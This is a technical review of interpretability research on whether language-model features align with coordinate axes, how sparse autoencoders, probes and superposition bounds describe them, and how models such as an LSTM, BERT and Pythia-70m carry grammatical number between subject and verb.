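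The main suspected cause of the favoured axes is Adam, a widely used algorithm for updating a network's weights, because it rescales the update to each weight separately. The forum post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that if someone rotates a network's parameters, trains it and then undoes the rotation, plain gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. Elhage and colleagues did not prove that Adam is responsible. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) treats the favoured axes as established, but notes that researchers have so far described them only as statistical anomalies, not by their function. The axes are unusual, but this doesn't show that they carry plural or past tense.

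Separately trained models don't share a basis either. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, inserted fixed rotations into small 12-layer language models before training. Twenty-five runs with thirteen different rotations reached the same quality. Two ordinary models with different random starts had matching output directions, but their frames for representing concepts were about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated frames would be. Oskin's averages exclude runs that failed to train properly, including four of nine ordinary runs.

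The angle between an internal direction and the output directions affects the model's behaviour, even though the angle to the coordinate axes seems to be mostly an accident of training. Oskin took the vectors that attention copies between tokens and rotated them by 10 degrees towards the direction that determines the next token. This harmed the model's predictions 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size.

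McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports a similar result for nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed the vectors of another worse than a constant guess would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two copies, the reconstruction came within 0.025 of its quality on the original copy, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If this is right, the 512 numbers that mark plural in one copy won't mark it in another unless they are rotated to match.

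Puzzlingly, however, McCann also found that the dictionary directions of two copies matched closely, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). A random rotation of a 512-dimensional space should turn almost every direction nearly perpendicular to where it started, so it should have destroyed this match too. McCann's explanation that the encoder reads from a rotated frame doesn't account for why the dictionary directions weren't rotated too.

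Researchers can also impose a shared basis. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) suggests doing this with little compute by copying the first few layers from a trained network, freezing them, and training only the later layers from a new random start.

### Can the signs of coordinates carry meaning?

Nalagatla argues in *Bag of Dims* that the standard basis is good enough, and proposes that the sign of each coordinate encodes content and its size encodes confidence. To test this on four language models, Nalagatla ran every vocabulary token through each model on its own and recorded the signs. For each of 175 categories, such as animals or emotions, Nalagatla used 50 example tokens to find the coordinates whose sign tends to distinguish its members from other tokens. The expected signs of these coordinates form the category's prototype, and a new token's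 score is the fraction of signs that match.

These scores separated the categories very well, with averages for the four models between 0.975 and 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a direct comparison on one model, a trained linear probe scored only 0.018 higher than the sign method. Signs also held much of the information needed for prediction. When Nalagatla set the size of every coordinate in the final vector to 1, the correct token stayed among the top five in about 60% to 93% of cases, depending on the model.

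The results are less favourable to single coordinates than they first appear. If we write a prototype as a vector $p$ with +1 or −1 for each of its $K$ coordinates and 0 elsewhere, the score is

$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{p \cdot \mathrm{sign}(h)}{K}\right),$$

where $h$ is the activation vector. This is a dot product with one direction, applied to a rounded version of the vector. The direction usually involves many coordinates. In an unsupervised version of the method, features in the Qwen 3.5-4B model used about 900 of its 2,560 coordinates. The best single coordinate for a category scored only 0.77 to 0.84 on average.

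Nalagatla's interventions also support this reading. Flipping the signs of a category's coordinates near the end of the model made the model much less likely to produce words from that category, while flipping the same number of random coordinates had a far smaller effect. But flipping one or a few coordinates did nothing, and the effect appeared only after about 200 to 500 flips.

A second problem is that sign counting should work in almost any basis. Take two vectors at an angle $\theta$ to each other and choose an axis at random. The two vectors have opposite signs on that axis only if the plane perpendicular to it passes between them, so they agree with probability

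$$1 - \frac{\theta}{180^\circ}.$$

Two vectors 60 degrees apart have the same sign on an average of two thirds of randomly chosen axes, and two vectors at right angles on half. With 2,560 axes, that is about 1,707 matches against 1,280, a difference that is easy to detect by counting. So if the vectors for animal words lie closer to one another than to those of other words, their signs will match more often even on randomly chosen axes.

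The natural check is to rotate all the vectors at random and repeat the analysis, but Nalagatla doesn't report doing this. The paper does include randomly initialized models, and in two of them the method detected none of the 175 categories. This shows that training organizes the categories, but not that it aligns them with the axes. Nalagatla also found that the signs of two coordinates share less than 0.006 bits on average, but independent coordinates can carry a property jointly, as in the earlier example where matching signs mean plural.

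Nalagatla claims only that the standard basis is sufficient for reading features, not that it is the only or best basis. The carriers could still be directions across many coordinates.

### Why a dictionary is not a basis

Sparse autoencoders look for such directions without labels. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write a simple one as an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a matrix $E$ and applies ReLU, which gives a strength for each of $m$ latents:

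$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex).$$

The decoder is the same weighted sum of dictionary directions as before, without the constant offset and with the directions as the columns of a matrix $D$:

$$\hat{x} = Df.$$

Training looks for matrices that make the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0.$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second counts the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much each one adds to the loss. In practice, researchers replace the count with a smoother penalty, because training needs a loss that changes gradually.

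An overcomplete dictionary is not a basis, so each vector can have many descriptions, and the loss determines which one is used. For the verbs in the rotation example, suppose a dictionary for the original vectors contains (1, 0) for plural, (0, 1) for past, and a third direction, (0.71, 0.71). The vector for *were* is (1, 1). We can build it from the plural and past directions with a strength of 1 each, or from the third direction alone with a strength of 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the first adds $2\lambda$ to the loss and the second adds only $\lambda$.

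The penalty thus selects one description, but the description with the lowest penalty need not be the grammatical one. Here it replaces two grammatical properties with a latent for the word *were*. In the same way, the penalty can cause two problems that interpretability researchers call feature splitting and feature absorption.

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a smaller dictionary's broad latent with several narrower ones. For example, a latent for plural nouns might split into one for people and one for animals. This could explain why a model has several latents for plurals, although they could also have different functions.

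Absorption happens when a narrow latent replaces a broad one on some of the inputs the broad one should cover. Every occurrence of *men* is plural, so a latent for *men* can include the plural direction. The general plural latent can then stay at zero for this word, which reduces the sparsity penalty. Used as a detector, the plural latent would respond to *dogs* and *papers* but not to *men*. The vector for *men* would still contain the plural information, and a linear probe could find it.

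The loss can also fail to determine which latents an autoencoder learns. Suppose activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle, and an autoencoder covers the circle with ten latents. Rotating all ten by the same angle leaves the average loss unchanged, so their final directions depend on the random initialization. Two autoencoders trained on the same model could then learn different latents for the same circle. Both sets would span the same plane, which suggests that the plane is a better candidate for the carrier than any one latent.

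### How many directions fit into a layer?

If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, we need to know how many it can store and still read. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish two parts of the linear representation hypothesis that researchers have often treated as equivalent. Linear representation is the sum of directions, $x = \sum_i z_i a_i$, where $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$. Linear accessibility is the possibility of reading $z_i$ with a dot product, for which each feature may have a separate vector $b_i$. The reading is

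$$b_i \cdot x = z_i (b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j (b_i \cdot a_j).$$

To keep the interference in the last sum small, $b_i$ must be nearly perpendicular to the directions that write the other features, but those writing directions needn't be perpendicular to one another. Suppose a model writes plural along (1, 0) and past along (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A dot product with (1, −1) recovers number exactly, and one with (0, 1) does the same for tense. So "the plural direction" could mean either the direction that writes plural or the one that reads it. The two nearly coincide if the reading and writing vectors all have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate.

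In this example the two writing directions form a basis, which is why exact reading is possible. With more features than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable, and the number of features that are active at once becomes important. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active, a number of dimensions on the order of

$$k^2 \log m$$

is enough to read them all linearly within a fixed error. The idea of the proof is simple. If the overlap between any two directions is below $\epsilon/k$, then $k$ active features together disturb a reading by less than $\epsilon$, and randomly chosen directions meet this condition. Squaring the number of stored features only doubles the required dimensions, whereas doubling the number of active features quadruples them.

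Garg and colleagues also prove that linear reading can't do much better, since it requires on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ dimensions. Nonlinear reading needs only about $k \log(m/k)$. These theorems show that large-scale superposition is possible, but they don't show that trained models use it.

Features with several dimensions take up more room. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, an earlier version of the paper by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, give a construction for this case. In $d$ dimensions, one can fit about $e^{Cd\delta^2}$ single directions whose overlaps stay below $\delta$, where $C$ is a constant. If the features have up to $q$ dimensions each, the construction guarantees only

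$$\frac{1}{q}\, e^{C(d/q^2)\delta^2}.$$

The exponent is a quarter as large for two-dimensional features. The reduction is probably smaller in real models, because many of their features may need only one dimension. But the reduction still favors using extra dimensions only where they help.

### Days of the week on a circle

A plane can hold one two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional features. In the rotation example, the plane of the four verbs splits into number and tense, though one could also call it a single two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation turns it into two statistically independent parts, or if it is a mixture of parts that never occur together, as when each breed of dog has its own axis. To test for independent parts, they search for the rotation that minimizes the mutual information between the coordinates. For the verbs,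 the coordinates share one bit of mutual information after the 45-degree rotation but none in the original position, so the plane is reducible.

They applied this test to groups of similar latents from sparse autoencoders. A circle is likely to produce such a group. Two latents that span the plane would usually both have to be active, but if many latents are spread around the circle, each point needs only a few neighbouring ones. In GPT-2, they found groups that arrange the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. All three ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups on a combined measure of irreducibility. For the days, the lowest mutual information over all rotations was 0.95 bits, so no choice of axes divides the circle into two independent properties. The four verbs also lie on a circle, so a circular shape alone doesn't show that a feature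 is irreducible.

To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it has the circles too.

They then changed the day inside the two larger models. They trained a probe to map activation vectors onto a circle, moved a vector's position on the circle from one day to another, and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the prompts, so any information about the day had to come from the circle. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

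Another experiment took the plane from a group of latents at layer 8 of Mistral instead of from a separate search. Intervening on this plane had a slightly weaker effect (−2.01 against −2.58, where lower is stronger). But the plane also worked when applied two layers earlier, scoring −2.32, while an ordinary probe fitted to layer 8 had no effect at that earlier layer. This is good reason to think the group of latents gave the right plane, even though no single latent was the carrier.

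Engels and colleagues found few other multidimensional features that they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare or whether the method misses them.

### Character counts on a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. They found that the model doesn't simply store this count along one direction, even though a linear probe explained 98.5% of the count's variance.

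They averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages, which formed a twisting curve. Ten latents covered this curve. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider for larger counts. These latents recurred in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split according to the line width. Either the ten latents or the position on the curve could describe the count.

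When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six-dimensional subspace, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break but changed little elsewhere. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they replaced the part of the vector in this subspace with the average for other character counts, which was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate direction for each count. On a straight line, 20 and 21 are close together but 20 and 150 are far apart along the same direction, which makes it hard for later layers to pick out one particular range. Giving every count a perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps nearby counts similar and distant ones distinct. Some attention heads use this shape by rotating the curve for the current count so that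 it lines up with a similar curve for the line width. The dot product of the two is large when the end of the line is near.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder breaks such shapes into pieces because it penalizes every active direction. Fel, Kowal and Byun describe an alternative from the interpretability company Goodfire in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*. Their method groups directions into blocks and limits the number of active blocks. Within an active block, the vector can use any combination of the directions without further penalty. On artificial data made by adding points from known shapes, the method recovered the shapes much better than a sparse autoencoder did.

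They then applied it to DINOv3, a vision model, with blocks of up to 16 dimensions. Across 32,000 concepts, the blocks effectively used two to four dimensions on average. In an older image model, where earlier researchers had found separate neurons and latents for curves at different angles, one block captured the whole range of angles.

We can't tell from the results how many dimensions linguistic properties need. Fel and colleagues suggest that visual concepts may have several dimensions because images are projections of three-dimensional scenes. Grammatical number in English has only two values, so we have no comparable reason to expect a plane or a curve.

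### Which version of the claim survives?

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can reply that a circle is still linear. It lies in a plane, a matrix can read the position on it, and the model can add it to everything else in the activation vector. Engels and colleagues accept this. The earlier title of their paper said that not all features are linear, and after discussion with other researchers they changed it to say that not all are "one-dimensionally linear". In their version of the hypothesis, the activation vector is

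$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is now a short list of numbers and the columns of $V_i$ span the subspace for feature $i$. This keeps the assumption that the vector is a sum of features, but gives up the assumption that each feature's value is a single number.

The reply is informative only if the subspaces are small. Any set of vectors lies in some subspace, even if it is the whole space, so calling a feature linear because it has a subspace rules out nothing by itself. The reply is informative for the days and the character count because they occupy only two and six dimensions, while a language model's vectors have hundreds or thousands.

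A plural direction is trivially a basis vector, because every vector except zero belongs to some basis. But a vector's coordinate along that direction depends on the rest of the basis. In the basis (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (3, 2) has a first coordinate of 3. If we keep (1, 0) but replace (0, 1) with (1, 1), the first coordinate becomes 1, since (3, 2) is one times (1, 0) plus two times (1, 1).

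The evidence fits the claim that, at a given layer of a given model, a property can have a small subspace, and the activation vector is approximately a sum of contributions from many such subspaces, which may overlap slightly. For a property with two values, the subspace may be a single direction. Researchers can choose any convenient basis within each subspace. The stronger claim, that a model's carriers together form a single basis, is hard to defend because it would require every carrier to be a single direction and would rule out superposition.

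## How do language models carry grammatical number?

Grammatical number is convenient to trace through a model because English verb forms depend on it. If a researcher changes the information about a subject's number inside a model, the model should produce a different verb form. Researchers have run such experiments since at least 2018 and have found number in single neurons in a recurrent network, in small subspaces in BERT, and in dictionary directions in more recent models.

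### Number neurons in a recurrent network

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a fixed set of memory cells after each word. The network had two layers of 650 neurons and was trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. They gave it sentence beginnings such as "the boy near the cars" and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to *greets* or *greet*. Then they set each neuron to zero in turn, repeating the test each time.

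The network had one neuron for plural subjects and another for singular ones. Removing neuron 776 lowered accuracy on beginnings like "the boys near the car" from 92.0% to 48.0%, which is about chance, but lowered it by less than 10 points when the subject was singular. Removing neuron 988 lowered accuracy on beginnings like "the boy near the cars" from 87.2% to 54.2%, but by less than 10 points when the subject was plural.

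These neurons mattered mainly when the verb was far from its subject. Removing either one made little difference in "the boy greets", or when an adverb or two came before the verb, because other neurons also carried the number. But those other neurons followed the most recent noun, so they switched from singular to plural at *cars*. The two long-distance neurons retained the subject's number with the help of a third, neuron 1150, which stayed active from the subject to the verb. Its connections to them kept later nouns from overwriting that number.

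### Linear encodings in BERT

BERT fills in missing words, so researchers can replace the verb with a placeholder and compare the probabilities of *goes* and *go*. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, trained a linear probe for number and then removed the component along the probe's direction $\theta$ from each activation vector $r$:

$$r' = r - \frac{\theta \cdot r}{\lVert \theta \rVert^2}\,\theta.$$

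Researchers trained a linear probe to find grammatical number in BERT's representation of the subject noun, removed the direction the probe used, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could find the number. Removing this information lowered BERT's accuracy on subject-verb agreement, so BERT had been using it.

The directions for nouns and verbs differed. Erasing the verb directions from the noun's vector did no harm, and neither did erasing the noun directions at the verb's position. In the first six layers, the probes' directions for nouns and verbs were roughly opposite, and in later layers they were mostly at right angles.

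Lasri and colleagues also found the layers where number moved from the noun to the verb. Erasing it at the noun hurt performance only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the verb's position hurt performance only after layer 9. Accuracy fell by only about 10% when they stopped the verb's position from attending to the noun, but by up to 40% when they stopped every token from attending to it. Most of the information must therefore have reached the verb's position through other tokens.

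Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tried to reverse number instead of erasing it. They used the same repeated probing to find up to eight perpendicular directions $b_j$ of length one. If $\lambda_j = b_j \cdot h$ is the coordinate of the vector $h$ along one of them, the altered vector is

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha \sum_j \lambda_j b_j.$$

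The intervention changes each coordinate $\lambda_j$ to $(1-\alpha)\lambda_j$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ erases number, and setting $\alpha = 2$ reverses each coordinate's sign. The effect was largest with eight directions and $\alpha = 5$, which multiplies each coordinate by −4.

BERT got 91.7% of verbs right before the intervention and 84.6% wrong after it was applied to all positions at layer 8. Intervening only at the subject had a much weaker effect, because some sentences show the subject's number twice. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", *admires* also shows that the author is singular, and intervening only at *author* had no effect on such sentences. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only *author* shows the number, and intervening there in any of the early layers brought accuracy close to zero.

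The intervention was also selective, as Harding's conditions require. When Hao and Linzen applied it to words other than nouns and verbs, BERT predicted those words as well as before. The same change along eight random directions raised BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of 52.8. Hao and Linzen replicated the main result on 25 versions of BERT with different random starting points.

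### Finding number in Pythia-70m

Both BERT studies began with labelled examples of singular and plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov instead trained sparse autoencoders without grammatical labels. They trained separate autoencoders on what each attention layer and each MLP adds to the residual stream, and on the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. They also trained smaller ones on the inner vectors of each attention head. Most of the autoencoders explained 80% to 90% of the variance in the vectors. Autoencoders trained on an untrained copy of Pythia-70m explained about as much, so this figure is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

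Their test sentences came in pairs that differed only in the number of one noun, such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". In some pairs a relative clause separated the subject from the verb ("The dogs that the woman sees"). In others the next verb belonged inside the clause ("The man that the dogs") and had to agree with the nearer noun. They also wrote 200 pairs with longer relative clauses.

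For the 367 verb pairs in their measure of the model's preference for singular verbs, they chose verbs whose two forms are each a single token, and left out words like *houses* that are usually nouns. For each verb $v$ they took the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of its two forms, and combined the results:

$$B = N \sum_v w_v\, c_v \ln \frac{P(v_{\text{singular}})}{P(v_{\text{plural}})}.$$

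The weight $w_v$ is $-1/\ln(P(v_{\text{singular}}) + P(v_{\text{plural}}))$, calculated before any intervention. A verb with a total probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.43, and one with 0.0001 gets 0.11, so common verbs count for more but don't dominate the score. Rare verbs get a lower weight because Pythia-70m often gets them wrong. For example, after "The dogs that the cat sees", it gives *shoots* a slightly higher probability than *shoot*. The factors $c_v$ and $N$ reduce the score if an intervention changes the verb's total probability or the probability that the model produces any verb. They shrink the score towards zero, so a disruptive intervention can look like a small change in grammatical number.

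A latent that changes the verb when a researcher adds it may play no role in ordinary agreement. Adding latent 961 of the fifth MLP generally made plural verbs more likely. In unaltered sentences, however, its strength depended on whether the noun inside the relative clause was singular or plural, even where the verb had to agree with the main subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore required a latent to have clearly different strengths in singular and plural sentences before they tested its effect on the verb. They define a latent's meaning by both these causes and these effects.

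### The route from noun to verb

A hypothesis written down before the search for latents describes how the model might continue "The man I saw yesterday" with *is*. Attention has to bring the number of *man* to the last token, *yesterday*, just as it has to bring the number of *men* to *park* in "the men in the park".

Each attention head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query of *yesterday* with the key of *man* is an attention score. A function called softmax turns the scores for all the tokens so far into weights that add up to 1. The head's output for token $j$ is the weighted sum of the values:

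$$o_j = \sum_{i \leq j} a_{j \to i}\, v_i.$$

If the score for *man* is 4 and the scores for the other four tokens are 1, *man* gets a weight of $e^4/(e^4 + 4e) \approx 0.83$, and the output is mostly the value vector for *man*.

The proposed route has five steps:

1. The embedding table gives *man* a vector that includes a direction for singular nouns. For a word like *deer*, a later layer would have to add this direction from context, as in "one deer".
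2. In some attention head, the value matrix turns this direction into a different one with the same meaning.
3. The key of *man* and the query of *yesterday* share a direction that identifies the subject of the coming verb. This gives *man* a high score, and the head copies its value vector to *yesterday*.
4. The head's output passes through another matrix, which turns the singular direction into one that calls for a singular verb. The model adds the result to the residual stream of *yesterday*.
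5. The stored vectors for *is*, *says* and *does* contain this last direction. Their dot products with the final vector are therefore higher, and so are their probabilities.

The results supported some of these steps better than others. For the first step, Solinsky and Pakhomov found the expected latents for plural nouns, but found those for singular nouns only in the sentences with longer clauses. For the second, they examined the links between earlier and later latents in the relative-clause sentences. In just over half of them, a single latent in one head's value vectors accounted for more than half of the effect.

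They could not confirm the third step. They chose an attention head that carried 56% of the effect of one plural-noun latent on one plural-verb latent, then removed 1,024 dictionary directions from its query vector, one at a time. About 11.0% of these removals cut the link by more than half, but so did 11.6% of removals of random directions. The dictionary therefore did not help explain why the last word attends to the subject.

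Other studies have found heads that do attend to the subject. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) describes heads in which verb positions attend strongly to the subject, and others that spread their attention over all the earlier words. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces agreement in Pythia-1b, a larger relative of Pythia-70m, and finds a single head that moves number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Replacing the subject's attention to itself with an average only lowered the agreement score from 3.48 to 3.43, so attention seems to contribute little to the number information at the noun. These results support the idea that heads move number, but they don't identify the direction that the key and the query are supposed to share.

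The results were better for the last two steps. The dictionary for the output table has one latent that favours singular verbs such as *is*, *includes* and *teaches*, and another that favours plural verbs such as *are*, *have* and *seem*. The plural latent also favours Portuguese *são* and French *sont* ("they are"), and Italian *hanno* ("they have").

When a verb is due, the singular-verb latent is present by default. In every set of sentences, the most important effect of a plural subject was to reduce this latent. Plural subjects also strengthened the plural-verb latent, but this mattered less.

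When other words came between the noun and the verb, information about number reached the verb by two paths. One went straight from the noun to the last token. The other went through the word right after the noun, such as *that* in "The dogs that the woman sees". At that word, one latent was stronger after singular subjects and another was stronger after plural subjects. The two had opposing effects on latent 429 of the fifth attention layer, which favours plural verbs. A plural noun therefore acted partly by weakening the singular latent, which would otherwise have suppressed latent 429. This second path is a small-scale version of the detour that Lasri and colleagues found in BERT.

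The longer path also causes mistakes. After a plural subject, latent 429 appears on every later word of the relative clause. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with *mother*, but latent 429 makes a plural verb more likely. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the latent from the last word, the preference for singular verbs increased. The latent correctly represents the number of *boys*, but the model applies that number to a verb that belongs to *mother*.

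### How large are the effects?

To measure a latent's influence, Solinsky and Pakhomov took its strength on the noun in the singular sentence and inserted it into the plural sentence, and then did the reverse. For a plural latent, the first change removes it and the second adds it. They expressed the effect of removal as a fraction of the full difference between the two sentences:

$$\frac{B_{\text{plural, latent removed}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}.$$

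Suppose $B$ is 3 after "The dog in the park" and 0 after "The dogs in the park". If removing a plural latent from *dogs* raises $B$ to 1.9, the effect is 0.63. An effect of 1 means that the model's preference between verb forms after the plural phrase now matches its preference after the singular one, and an effect above 1 means that $B$ rises past its singular value.

They repeated this test on Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.1-8b, which have about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. In these models they examined only the embedding table, so the replication covers the marking of nouns but not the route to the verb. The strongest latent in each model had the following effects:

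| Model | Sentence type | Removing plural | Adding plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | Prepositional phrase | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-70m | Relative clause | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-70m | Verb inside the clause | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Verb inside the clause | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | Prepositional phrase | 0.33 | 0.67 |
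| Llama-3.1-8b | Relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | Verb inside the clause | 0.88 | 0.96 |

In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural latent had a much larger effect than adding it. In Llama, the opposite was true in all three types of sentence. Llama also had the only singular latent that passed the test in any of the three embedding tables. That latent had an effect of 0.32 in each direction, but only where the verb was inside the clause.

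Pythia's latents overlap considerably. In the relative-clause sentences, eight plural latents had removal effects between 0.20 and 0.64, which add up to 3.60. If the latents contributed separately and the verb preference were a simple sum, the total couldn't exceed 1. The effects of adding the same latents one at a time total only 0.79. The two larger models each had one dominant plural latent and at most two weaker ones in any type of sentence.

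### Is there a single plural direction?

These experiments make it difficult to speak of a single plural direction in a model, partly because the direction depends on where in the model one looks, as Solinsky and Pakhomov expected. The clearest evidence comes from BERT, where directions that Hao and Linzen took from the subject had no effect in the last three layers, while directions taken from the verb's position lowered accuracy to 7.6% at layer 12.

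A grammar gives both a plural noun and an upcoming plural verb the value number = plural, but a model might encode "this noun is plural" in one place and "say a plural verb" in another. Finding different latents in Pythia-70m doesn't settle this, because each layer has its own dictionary, and two dictionaries can list the same direction under different index numbers. But Solinsky and Pakhomov think that the plural-verb latents in the late layers belong to the output table.

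Some latents are also narrower than the grammatical category. One plural latent in Pythia's embedding table responds most strongly to words for people and organizations, such as *citizens*, *farmers*, *women* and *agencies*. Another responds most strongly to words for objects (*balloons*, *trucks*, *transistors*), and a third to words from art, religion and learning (*poems*, *monks*, *textbooks*). The model may distinguish several kinds of plural, or this may be feature splitting. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect such splitting in other layers, where pairs of number latents behaved almost identically. A simple check would be to remove only what the latents have in common and see whether the verb changes after both *citizens* and *balloons*.

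Other latents matter only in certain sentences. For example, the model uses latent 429 to produce plural verbs only when other words separate the subject from the verb, so testing only "the men" and "the man" would not reveal its role. Similarly, the LSTM relied on its two number neurons only over longer distances.

Finally, Pythia-70m has latents that are present on plural nouns but have no important effect on the verb. They may affect something the experiment didn't measure, such as whether the model later writes *they* or *it*. They may also affect the verb slightly, since Solinsky and Pakhomov counted a latent as important only above a threshold of 0.2.

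### Is number privative in these models?

Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that number in Pythia-70m is mostly privative, meaning that plural nouns have a mark that singular nouns lack. They conclude this because the autoencoders found plural latents in the embedding tables but almost no singular ones, and because removing a plural latent usually had a larger effect than adding one.

The difference between removing and adding is weak evidence for this conclusion, because a privative code doesn't by itself predict that adding the plural will work badly. If number is privative, the vector for *man* is $x$ and the vector for *men* is $x + p$. Removing $p$ from *men* then gives exactly the vector for *man*, and adding $p$ to *man* gives exactly the vector for *men*, so both effects should be 1.

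One explanation is that the model switches to a plural verb only when several plural latents are active together. Suppose, for example, that the shift in verb preference equals the square of the share of the plural signal present. Removing a quarter of the signal from a plural noun then has an effect of $1 - 0.75^2 \approx 0.44$, while adding a quarter to a singular noun has an effect of $0.25^2 \approx 0.06$. One of Pythia's latents has effects of 0.45 and 0.06 in the relative-clause sentences. The calculation does not depend on whether singular nouns have a mark of their own.

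A binary code could also produce this pattern. If *man* has a singular direction, adding the plural direction gives the noun two conflicting marks, so the verb may well stay singular. Removing the plural direction from *men* leaves it with no mark, and the model may default to a singular verb. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could add all the plural latents to *man* at once. This should switch the verb almost completely if the code is privative, but if the code is binary, the switch should remain incomplete until the researcher also removes the singular direction.

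The lack of singular latents is better evidence, but it may come from the autoencoder. Suppose the model represents singular nouns as $n + s$ and plural nouns as $n + p$, which is a binary code. A dictionary could contain the directions $n + s$ and $p - s$. It would describe singular nouns with the first direction alone and plural nouns with the sum of the two:

$$(n + s) + (p - s) = n + p.$$

This looks privative, and it uses fewer latents than a dictionary with separate directions for noun, singular and plural. A dictionary with one latent for $n + s$ and another for $n + p$ would be sparser still and would look binary, so sparsity doesn't force this outcome. One could test for the problem by training autoencoders on samples with mostly plural nouns. If singular then became the marked value, the apparent privative code would come from the training sample.

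Verb number in Pythia-70m doesn't seem to be privative either. The model's most influential verb latent is for singular verbs, but it also has one for plural verbs. English endings have a similar asymmetry, since most nouns take *-s* in the plural and most verbs take it in the singular. Testing a language in which both forms have endings, such as Italian with *parla* ("speaks") and *parlano* ("speak"), would help separate number from word form. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) already compares agreement across languages by swapping the outputs of attention heads between prompts, and a similar method could compare latents.

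The singular may be the default only for verbs, while nouns are marked as either singular or plural. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found a default of this kind in the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues had studied. They split each verb form's score into contributions from the subject, from other words, and from constants in the network's weights. Plural verbs depended strongly on the subject, but singular verbs did not.

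Yet the same network has a neuron for singular subjects. Lakretz and colleagues tested sentences like "the boy openly and deliberately greets", which have no plural noun before the verb. Removing the singular neuron lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 82%, which should not have happened if singular verbs were purely a default. Removing the plural neuron lowered accuracy on the matching plural sentences from 99.3% to 79.2%. The researchers also suggested that the network might default to the plural, because English plural verb forms are identical to the infinitive and therefore more frequent. A network can evidently have a default output and still have separate neurons for singular and plural.

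A researcher could test whether the asymmetry in Pythia-70m comes from a default for verbs by repeating the interventions and measuring whether the model continues "The man hurt" with *himself* or *themselves*. The asymmetry should change if it comes from a default for verbs, and appear again if it comes from the noun.

The autoencoder may also have captured the singular direction poorly, which would explain why singular interventions are weaker. Perhaps it spread the direction over many latents, each with an effect below 0.2. Solinsky and Pakhomov tested every latent in the embedding dictionaries, but only one at a time, so they could have missed a direction divided this way.

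A method that doesn't depend on a dictionary would avoid this problem, but Hao and Linzen's experiment doesn't settle the question either. They assumed a two-sided code, with singular and plural on opposite sides of zero. If singular subjects had been at zero, multiplying their coordinates by −4 would have changed nothing. The 84.6% error rate suggests they weren't at zero, provided the test set contained a fair number of singular subjects. But the position of zero may not distinguish the two codes. If a privative code gives singular nouns the value 0 and plural nouns the value 2, and the network subtracts 1 from everything, the values become −1 and 1, as in a two-sided code.

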